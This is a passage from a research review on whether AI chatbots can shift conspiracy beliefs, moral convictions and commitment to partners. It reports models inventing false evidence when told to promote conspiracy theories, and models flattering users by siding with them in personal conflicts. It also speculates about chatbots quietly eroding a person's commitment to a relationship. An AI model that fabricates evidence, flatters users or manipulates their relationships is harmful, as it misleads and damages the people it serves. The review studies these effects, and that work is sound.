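| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for the theories just as readily.

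These experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the most reliable figure is the total difference between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment.

Everyone in these experiments started out uncertain. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. In one sitting, this rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second AI corrected the false claims. Because no participant began with a firm view, the experiments don't show that an AI can make a person who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory believe it. Costello and colleagues leave that test to future work.

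The corrections also worked well on average. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. But the corrections came within minutes, and the researchers told people that the AI had probably misled them. People who had believed the theory for a month, or had defended it to friends, might be harder to correct.

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side it took. The updating formula predicts this if trust increases the weight people give to a message whether or not it is true. Frequent users of AI changed their minds less. Political identification made no reliable difference, but the theories varied so much in subject that this is weak evidence about identity-linked ones.

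### Whether truth has an advantage

True claims might persuade better than false ones because more good evidence supports them, but liars can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. In the first two experiments, these advantages seem to have cancelled out on average. Participants had no way to check facts during the conversation. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's arguments as somewhat stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They also said they learned more new information in that case, possibly because they had already heard the standard explanation of the event.

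Large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The limits of the scale explain some of this gap, because the average starting point was 55. If starting ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants had no room to rise 40 points, while only about a tenth had no room to fall that far. Among people with enough room, the shares would be about 18% and 10%, so large changes would still be more common toward the truth, but by a smaller margin.

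Truth had a much clearer advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell by almost two-thirds, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

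Weaker arguments seem to have contributed at least as much to the drop as the AI's failures to promote the theory, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to those failures. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points lost, and the failures for about 3.

The accuracy instruction did not fully remove the effect, because true statements can mislead. An AI can list suspicious coincidences and leave out their ordinary explanations. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem. In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points even in the conversations with the most accurate claims.

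When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three recent models mostly complied. Fact-checking rated 41% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made for the theories as false, compared with 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini was the least persuasive of the three, but the difference was too small to suggest that people reliably notice invented evidence.

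Truth may have more of an advantage among people who already know something. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, confidence protected people who had the right answer much more than people who had the wrong one. Experiments with uncertain participants can't detect this advantage, because they leave out everyone with a confident, well-founded view.

### What people would share

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted participants who gave a rating above 50 as willing to share.

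After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share willing to post in support of it rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not change reliably with Gemini.

People may worry about looking foolish if they spread a false claim, and may need less confidence to stay quiet or express doubt. The difference appeared even among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Some of them may have become more careful about what they would say in public without changing their minds. The posts were also imaginary, and people wrote them just after a conversation with an AI. In a real online group where most members believe the theory, posting against it could be socially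 riskier than posting in support of it.

### People who did not give way

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that average changes in ratings miss much of what happens in these conversations. They draw on their analysis of the public transcripts from the 2024 experiments, where they found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their conspiracy theory.

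Some of these people dismissed the AI as naive. One wrote that it "can't distinguish nuance" and that it accepted whatever it had been told. Others thought liberals had programmed it, and some became angry, including one who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues use the term "negative anthropomorphism" for attributing human faults, such as gullibility, to a machine. They recommend measuring what people think of an AI before it starts to argue, because those opinions alone may lead people to reject its evidence.

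Their second objection is that the facts may not explain the whole effect. A single paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words of conversation, in which the AI often asked open questions, affirmed what people had said and summarized their views. Counsellors use these techniques to help people change. The third objection is that a failed attempt could strengthen some people's beliefs, or their distrust of AI.

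Costello, Pennycook and Rand supported the transcript analysis, and they concede part of the second objection in their 2024 paper. They say the conversations mixed argument with social cues, which makes the psychological process hard to confirm. Later experiments narrowed the possibilities. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, it also persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human. The result for flat contradiction among Republicans also suggests that changing confidence in a specific claim requires evidence.

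Whether arguing with an AI can strengthen a conspiracy belief is harder to assess. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from a public website where anyone could argue with the AI about a conspiracy theory. Of the visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of the theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after.

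These visitors had chosen to test themselves against a debunking AI, and some were probably joking. The website also had no control group, and random variation alone would raise some people's ratings. If arguing with an AI strengthens some beliefs, more people should become more certain after arguing with one than after chatting with one about cats and dogs. Researchers could check this with the 2024 data.

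### How firmly people hold these beliefs

In the 2024 control groups, conspiracy beliefs were stable without counterevidence. Members wrote out their theory and the evidence for it, talked about something else, and then gave ratings only 1% to 3% lower on average. If they had held their theories only weakly, their ratings should have drifted or fallen more.

Some believers seem to have doubts of their own. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), believers' conviction weakened when they reflected on the uncertainties in their theory, with or without a chatbot. The researchers warn that the believers who pose the greatest danger to society may be immune.

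The idea that conspiracy beliefs are poorly defended explains more of the research findings. Someone can believe a theory for years because nobody they know can answer their specific evidence for it. When an AI answers that evidence, the belief weakens and stays weaker, since the person has no reason to return to an argument that has failed. This would also explain why general debunking, which doesn't address each person's specific evidence, has achieved so little.

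But a person whose belief falls by a fifth, from 80 to 64, still thinks the theory is probably true. Almost three-quarters of the people who argued with the AI in the first 2024 experiment stayed at or above the midpoint. Some probably had more evidence than three rounds could cover. For others, the belief may depend less on evidence than on distrust of institutions or a broader worldview, which would fit the smaller effects among people with little trust and people who rated the theory very important.

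Most of the conspiracy beliefs in these experiments therefore seem to have been stable but poorly defended. A smaller number were firmly held and only partly open to specific evidence. The experiments recruited ordinary survey participants, so the balance could differ among people who organize their lives around a theory, for instance by joining groups or attending events.

Researchers could distinguish how well people can defend a conspiracy belief from how firmly they hold it by asking beforehand which rebuttals they already know. People who have never heard a good answer to their evidence should change their minds most, while those who know the usual answers and reject them should barely change theirs unless the AI offers a new one.

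## Moral convictions and sacred values

Some people oppose the death penalty because they think it doesn't deter murder. Others think the state has no right to kill, and would still think so if each execution prevented several murders. A chatbot could change the first group's minds with good evidence on deterrence, but the same evidence gives the second group no reason to change theirs. Many psychologists therefore expect moral commitments to resist persuasion, and some have found that certain offers make people defend these commitments harder.

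### How a moral conviction differs from a strong attitude

Moral conviction is the sense that an attitude is a matter of right and wrong. In 2005, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis asked whether it was just another part of attitude strength. Luttrell and Togans (2021) give the example of two people who are against eating meat, one because they think meat production is immoral and the other because they dislike the taste.

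*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes moral convictions from preferences and conventions. People treat preferences as matters of taste and tolerate different preferences in others. They treat conventions as binding only within a group, so an American can think it wrong to drive on the left at home and fine in Britain. They experience moral convictions as true everywhere, regardless of the law.

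An attitude can be extreme, certain and important without being moral. A violinist may care intensely about which strings to use and be sure of the choice, yet see nothing wrong with other violinists using different ones. No issue is moral for everyone, either. Some people favour legal abortion simply because they want protection against an unwanted pregnancy. For this reason, Skitka and colleagues ask people directly how strongly their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. Across 21 issues, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and universally valid (0.44), and differences in attitude strength did not explain the link.

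People also seem to hold moral convictions independently of authorities and peers. Americans with a moral conviction against torture resisted a majority that supported torturing suspected terrorists. This is evidence about the influence of the speaker more than the influence of the argument. Someone who doesn't care what a chatbot or a majority thinks may still respond to a good moral argument.

### Sacred values and identity fusion

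In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. They call exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. Putting a price on a friendship shows that you don't understand friendship, so even considering an offer of money for one can feel like a betrayal.

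According to their model, people respond to a taboo trade-off with moral outrage and moral cleansing. Moral outrage includes anger, contempt and a wish to punish whoever proposed the trade. Moral cleansing is doing something to reaffirm the value, even if the person only thought about the trade before rejecting it. The model predicts that both reactions will be stronger the longer someone considers the offer.

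People can be more flexible about sacred values than they sound. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that they often accept a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For example, a hospital that saves money by refusing to pay for a child's operation will cause outrage, but many people will accept the same decision if the hospital says the money will save other children.

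Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, a cause or another person. William Swann and his colleagues, who developed the idea, argue that fused people experience an attack on the group as an attack on themselves. Researchers measure fusion with a cause by asking how much people agree with statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control."

Sacred values, moral convictions and identity fusion overlap. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) measured all three in six studies of gun rights and abortion, and reported correlations of 0.53 to 0.72 between sacred values and moral convictions. Fusion was the best predictor of whether people said they would fight or die for their cause. In the last study, giving some participants feedback that contradicted how they saw themselves strengthened the link between willingness to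 sacrifice and both fusion and moral conviction. A chatbot that belittles a committed person might therefore make them more extreme, though the studies measured willingness to sacrifice only by questionnaire.

### Offering money for a sacred value

The best-known test of how people respond to material incentives comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they said they would reject a compromise however much it benefited their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

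Ginges and colleagues then described a hypothetical peace deal. They randomly assigned each participant to hear the basic compromise, that compromise plus a material benefit, or that compromise plus a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows one deal for each group.

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
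| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists in all three groups. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would report intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by about three-quarters. People who heard about a concession didn't think the deal was more likely to succeed, so they probably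 weren't responding to its practical value.

Non-monetary benefits, which look less like a bribe, also backfired. In a second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war. A chatbot arguing for a compromise might say something similar.

The researchers randomly assigned which deal each participant judged, but not whether the participant was an absolutist. Absolutists may have differed from others in religion, trust or experience of violence, and any of these could explain why they reacted differently. Participants also only judged a proposal, and nobody argued with them about whether the land was sacred.

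People may still change their minds when a message angers them. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes an experiment in which researchers told about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for certain values. This made participants angrier when the value was sacred, but they lowered their own willingness to fight by a similar amount for sacred and ordinary values. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two.

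### What this predicts for AI

A chatbot will probably do badly if it treats a sacred value as one consideration to weigh against others. In the British policy experiments, models persuaded people best by supplying many facts. On a sacred value, a long list of practical benefits will probably fail, and it could backfire, because each benefit reminds people of a trade-off they consider forbidden. Tetlock's model implies that a longer conversation of this kind would make things worse.

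It is safer to predict that arguments will fail than that they will backfire. Ginges and colleagues found a backlash against offers, but Guess and Coppock found none against information, even about the death penalty. People may react differently to information such as "your town would be richer without the settlement" than to an offer such as "we will pay you to leave," even if both refer to the same sum.

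### Moral arguments for moral attitudes

Moral attitudes may resist practical arguments because those arguments don't address the moral concerns behind them. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Andrew Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty tested this on hundreds of people who supported legalizing marijuana. Some read an essay that called legalization unwise and impractical because it would be costly and hard to regulate. Others read one that called it immoral because it would harm marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. On average, the two sets of arguments were equally compelling.

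As earlier research predicted, the practical essay had less effect on people who saw legalization as a moral issue, but the moral essay persuaded them more. Among people who did not see the issue as moral, the moral essay did no better than the practical one and sometimes did worse. Luttrell reports the same pattern for attitudes to recycling. So having a moral basis doesn't make an attitude resistant to every argument.

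Moral reframing applies this idea to political opponents by appealing to their own values. A campaigner might describe pollution to conservatives as contamination of something pure, or military spending to liberals as a route to social equality. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reviews experiments in which this worked and also lists several failures. In one of the successful experiments, canvassers fitted their case for abortion rights to the values each voter had expressed.

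People rarely use moral reframing unprompted. When researchers asked participants to write to political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Some people feel it is dishonest to argue from values they don't share. A chatbot will argue from whatever values its instructions specify, so AI could make moral reframing much more common.

Yet moral reframing made models less persuasive in the British experiments, and appeals to people's values gave no clear advantage with Republicans who believed in election fraud. The marijuana experiment suggests that the British result may have arisen because moral arguments work better than practical ones only among people who see the issue as moral. If a moral argument did 3 points better among the 20% of people who see an issue that way and 2 points worse among everyone else, its average effect would be 1 point lower (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 ×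 2 = −1). Researchers could test this explanation by asking people about their moral convictions before a conversation and randomly assigning the AI to argue in moral or practical terms.

Moral arguments can also make an attitude harder to change later. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* reports three experiments, with a total of 4,756 Americans, on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also made people less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue as a moral one, while the practical messages made them less likely to see it that way. A chatbot that persuades people with moral arguments may leave them with a firmer view than they had before.

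### Conversations about prejudice

Canvassers have reduced prejudice, which many psychologists regard as deeply ingrained, by exchanging experiences with voters. The journal *Science* retracted a 2014 study of canvassing on gay marriage after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found problems with it (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016). Broockman and Kalla then tested canvassing properly in South Florida (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016). Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to transgender people's experiences. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, according to Chipman's (2016) account of the study for Stanford.

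In a 2020 paper, Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments on attitudes toward transgender people and unauthorized immigrants. In one, canvassers who used only arguments had no measurable effect on views about immigrants. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories without judging the voter reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

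It isn't clear why the stories work. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) discusses later experiments in which hearing about another group's experiences changed several things that might reduce prejudice. But a conversation can change both empathy and prejudice without one causing the other. The canvassing experiments are also only indirect evidence about moral conviction, because people can be prejudiced without thinking of their prejudice as a principle.

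Although a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, it can affect how people think about another group. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 White Americans exchange five rounds of messages with GPT-4o about Latine immigrants. Conversations that stressed a shared identity, either alone or alongside a separate one, made people less likely to see immigrants purely as a separate group. But the researchers stress the gap between this change in thinking and people's behaviour.

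### Models that favour a moral principle

Early experiments on AI's influence on moral judgements often used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. But they only read a fixed text and could not reply to the chatbot.

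In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to favour deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other to favour utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being.

Ten of the dilemmas set a harmful act against a large benefit, such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. In the other ten, a similar act brought a smaller benefit, so both theories rejected it. If R is the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harmful act, the standard scoring method gives

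U = R(small benefit) − R(large benefit)

D = R(large benefit) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on outcomes, and D measures how often they reject harm when outcomes don't decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of ten small-benefit acts and five of ten large-benefit acts scores U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If a chatbot persuades them to reject two more of the large-benefit acts, U falls to 0.2 and D rises to 0.88.

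In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. They averaged about 50 exchanges with the model. The table shows the differences between the two randomly assigned groups in standard deviations.

| Inclination | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (D), higher with the deontological model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
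| Outcome-based (U), higher with the utilitarian model | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Both effects are large and lasted until the follow-up, although the gap in rule-based thinking shrank by about two-fifths. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized the models' arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may simply have remembered what they had decided with the AI. Testing them on new dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether they had adopted a principle.

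A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that answered the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with this group, the deontological model raised rule-based thinking by 0.77 SD and lowered outcome-based thinking by 0.75 SD. The utilitarian model raised outcome-based thinking by 0.67 SD and did not reliably change rule-based thinking.

Participants then rated 11 imaginary policies that the models had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model lowered agreement with 10 of them by strengthening participants' rule-based thinking. This effect was an estimated 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for abortion rights and 0.22 for legal euthanasia. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy.

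These estimates multiply the model's effect on rule-based thinking by the strength of the relationship between rule-based thinking and views on the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first quantity but not the second. For example, religious people may be both more inclined to think in rules and more opposed to abortion. In that case, changing how someone thinks about dilemmas wouldn't necessarily change their view of abortion.

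It is also odd that the deontological model appeared to turn people against gun restrictions, torture, abortion rights and compulsory military service alike. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-based thinkers avoid responsibility for any change that might be wrong. Deontology rejects the harmful act in all 20 dilemmas, so a simpler explanation may be that people who had just agreed with the model repeatedly that a proposal was unacceptable kept saying no.

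### Judging a case and living by a conviction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In other conversations, a neutral chatbot discussed something else.

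When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral conversations barely changed.

Part of this could be regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. The neutral conversations covered cases with an average rating near the middle of the scale, so upward and downward drift would have cancelled out. Drift also tends to grow with the time between ratings, which might explain why the effect seemed to strengthen. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most convincing check would compare cases that started with the same rating.

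The effect on moral judgment hardly extended to punishment. People who came to see an act as less immoral did not reliably want a lighter penalty for it, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

Neither Teng and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues asked participants whether their answers reflected a moral conviction, although their papers describe changes in moral values and human morality. By Skitka's standard, we therefore can't tell whether any convictions changed. Most people have never had to decide whether to torture a suspect, so their answer may be a weak attitude about a moral subject, which the psychology of attitude strength predicts will be easy to change.

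A conviction that someone lives by is tied to their habits and relationships as well as their moral judgments. A chatbot might persuade a vegetarian that it would be acceptable to eat a hen that had died of old age, but the vegetarian would still have years of habit, friends who know about the commitment, and no wish to eat the hen. They could accept the argument without changing how they live, while giving up vegetarianism would disrupt much of their daily life. Research on political action also suggests that persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

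A community may also proclaim a value to be infinitely important while its members' choices show otherwise, as Tetlock and colleagues point out. Questionnaires could therefore exaggerate how firmly people hold sacred values, just as dilemmas could exaggerate how easily AI changes moral convictions.

### Religion and other sacred values

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can change people's religious beliefs, or persuade them to give up a sacred value when something real is at stake. The experiment by Rabb and colleagues on antisemitic conspiracy theories comes closer than most. Its 1,224 participants believed theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic identity, but the AI disputed factual claims and did not ask anyone to abandon their faith.

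Religious people may be more willing to listen to an AI than their leaders' warnings suggest. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often, mainly because they sought more moral advice in general and partly because they saw AI as more of a moral authority. But asking a chatbot how to treat a difficult neighbour is very different from letting it argue against God, and someone may ask for that advice because of their faith.

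Zheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment. The robots preached in favour of religion, so listeners weren't giving in to an argument against it. A machine may be unconvincing when it preaches a faith it cannot hold. That would make AI bad at promoting religion, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether it could talk believers out of theirs.

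Researchers could study sacred values without attacking anyone's faith by letting people choose between keeping a payment and giving it to a cause they call sacred. Before the choice, an AI would give practical reasons for keeping the money, argue for spending it on another sacred cause, or talk about something unrelated. If Tetlock is right, the practical reasons should not reduce donations and may increase them, while the appeal to another sacred cause should lead more people to give less to their own.

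## Commitment to a partner and to friends and family

Relationship commitment is the intention to stay with a partner, along with attachment to the relationship and a long-term view of it. It is harder for a chatbot to argue against than a conspiracy theory or a moral conviction, which involve claims that someone could dispute, because people can agree with every criticism of their partner and still intend to stay. Psychologists explain commitment mainly by what people get from a relationship, what they would lose by leaving and what alternatives they have, and a chatbot could affect all three without telling anyone to leave.

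### Why people stay

According to *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011), psychologists in 1976 could explain why people like each other but not why they stay together. The paper illustrates this with a story from that year, when Caryl Rusbult was a graduate student driving from Los Angeles to North Carolina. Her companion asked why people stick with their partners, and Rusbult described research on attraction for most of the way through Arizona and New Mexico. At the Texas border, her companion politely asked the question again.

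Rusbult's answer was the investment model. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, wrote it as two equations:

satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − expectations

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

Rewards include shared interests and a partner's sense of humour, while costs include arguments and lost freedom. Expectations are what a person thinks relationships in general should provide. The relevant alternative is the best one available, which could be another partner, living alone or spending more time with friends. Investments are what a person would lose by leaving, such as shared friends, memories and possessions, and the time and effort they have put in.

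Suppose Dana's relationship has rewards of 8 and costs of 3, and she expects 2. Her satisfaction is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. With alternatives worth 2 and investments worth 5, her commitment is 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. If the rewards fall to 5, her satisfaction drops to 0, but her commitment falls only to 3 because she has invested a lot in the relationship and her alternatives aren't much better. Without those investments, her commitment would be −2.

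To test the model, Rusbult followed 34 students in new relationships for seven months and sent them a questionnaire every 17 days. Their commitment grew as their satisfaction and investments increased and their alternatives got worse. Changes in costs had no significant effect on satisfaction. Ten of the relationships ended. Students whose partners left them had kept investing heavily while their alternatives got worse, although their satisfaction had grown relatively little.

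*Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003) combined 52 studies with 11,582 participants. The table shows each factor's correlation with commitment, and how many standard deviations (SD) commitment changed with a one-SD increase in that factor when the other two stayed the same.

| Factor | Correlation with commitment | Separate contribution (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.68 | 0.51 |
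| Quality of alternatives | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Investments | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Together, the three factors accounted for 61% of the variation in commitment. Across 12 of the studies, commitment correlated at 0.47 with whether people later stayed or left. The model also works for jobs, but Le and Agnew found that it works better for relationships.

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires in which the same people rated their satisfaction, alternatives, investments and commitment. Someone in a good mood may rate all of them favourably, and being committed may make people more satisfied. A few experiments have varied the factors, but with imaginary couples or with government policies such as the American "war on terror". The model is good at predicting who will stay, but there is less evidence about what happens when something changes one of the factors, as a chatbot might.

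Later researchers added two influences on commitment. People who have made more plans with their partner are more committed, even after accounting for what they have already invested. People are also more committed when they think those who matter to them approve of the relationship. In a 2004 study by Paul Etcheverry and Christopher Agnew, this perceived approval helped predict who was still together about eight months later, apparently because it affected commitment.

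The investment model also explains why someone might stay with an abusive partner. Rusbult and John Martz studied women at a shelter and found that alternatives and investments strongly predicted which of them stayed committed and went back, while satisfaction was a weak predictor at best. Going back could be a rational choice, since many of the women may have had little money, nowhere else to live or too much to lose.

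Researchers have found that the model fits friendships too. It probably also applies to relatives, though leaving a family is less clear-cut than leaving a partner. A sister is irreplaceable and shares decades of history with her siblings, so they will probably keep the relationship even when they find her difficult. They are more likely to cut back on phone calls than to break off contact, so a study that recorded only complete breaks would miss most of the damage.

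### How committed people protect a relationship

Commitment also affects how people see other potential partners. In the first of three studies in *Resisting Temptation* (Johnson and Rusbult, 1989), people who stayed in their relationship came to think less of these alternatives over time, while people who left came to think more of them. In the second, which used a computer dating service, the most committed people played down alternatives most when judging very attractive ones as partners for themselves.

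These two results could mean that commitment makes other people seem less attractive. But people who see little appeal in others may also find it easier to stay committed, as the investment model predicts. In the third study, a simulation, people devalued alternative partners more when commitment was high, which supports the first explanation. In all three studies, Johnson and Rusbult found that devaluing alternatives was more closely linked to commitment than to satisfaction.

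People may not defend a relationship against every threat. According to *The commitment calibration hypothesis* (1999), they do so when the size of the threat matches their level of commitment. The researchers compared how people judged an attractive person with how they judged the same person after learning that he or she was attracted to them. If the hypothesis is right, very committed people may do nothing about a minor threat because they don't see it as a threat.

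Committed people also put up with more from their partner. *Accommodation Processes in Close Relationships* (Rusbult, Verette and colleagues, 1991) defines accommodation as resisting the urge to retaliate when a partner behaves badly and responding constructively instead. Someone whose partner snaps at them might ask what is wrong, or let it pass and wait for a better moment, rather than threaten to leave or ignore the partner for the evening. People who were more committed, more satisfied or more heavily invested accommodated more.

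Accommodation can strengthen both partners' commitment. When one partner forgives a careless remark, the other may see this as a sign of caring and become more trusting and more willing to forgive. Anything that makes one partner less forgiving could start the same process in reverse.

### What this predicts for AI

A committed person will probably resist if a chatbot tells them to leave their partner. They can make excuses for the partner, find fault with the alternatives, or decide that the chatbot doesn't understand the relationship. Even if they accept its criticism of the partner, this mainly reduces their satisfaction and doesn't change their investments or alternatives. If they are married, they have also made a public promise, which may make leaving even harder.

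Advice that changes how someone sees their partner, or what they think is normal, could weaken commitment without provoking this resistance. Suppose a chatbot convinces Dana that a good partner always knows when something is wrong. If her expectations rise from 2 to 4, her satisfaction falls from 3 to 1 and her commitment from 6 to 4, even though her partner hasn't changed. The chatbot hasn't criticized her partner, so she has no criticism to reject.

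A chatbot could also weaken commitment by acting like a disapproving friend. If it agrees with every complaint, Dana may feel that an outside observer thinks badly of her relationship. An evening with a sympathetic chatbot might also serve as an alternative to the relationship, as time with friends does in Rusbult's account. But a chatbot could also strengthen commitment by explaining the partner's point of view or questioning unrealistic expectations.

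Weakening a commitment is not always harmful, for example when a partner is abusive. The shelter study suggests that criticizing the abusive partner would achieve little. Information about housing, money and legal protection should help more, because it improves the person's alternatives.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm what users think or do whether or not this is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

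The researchers first measured sycophancy in 11 language models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

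The 51% is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and choosing at random would have favored the user about half the time. The general advice questions are better evidence, because the researchers could compare the models' answers with human answers to the same questions. People endorsed what the advice-seeker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models endorsed it far more often.

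In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who got supportive replies and people who got critical ones.

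| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling right | Decrease in willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, with a live conversation | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions about apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Neither a warm tone in the reply nor the label for who wrote it reliably changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it didn't influence them more.

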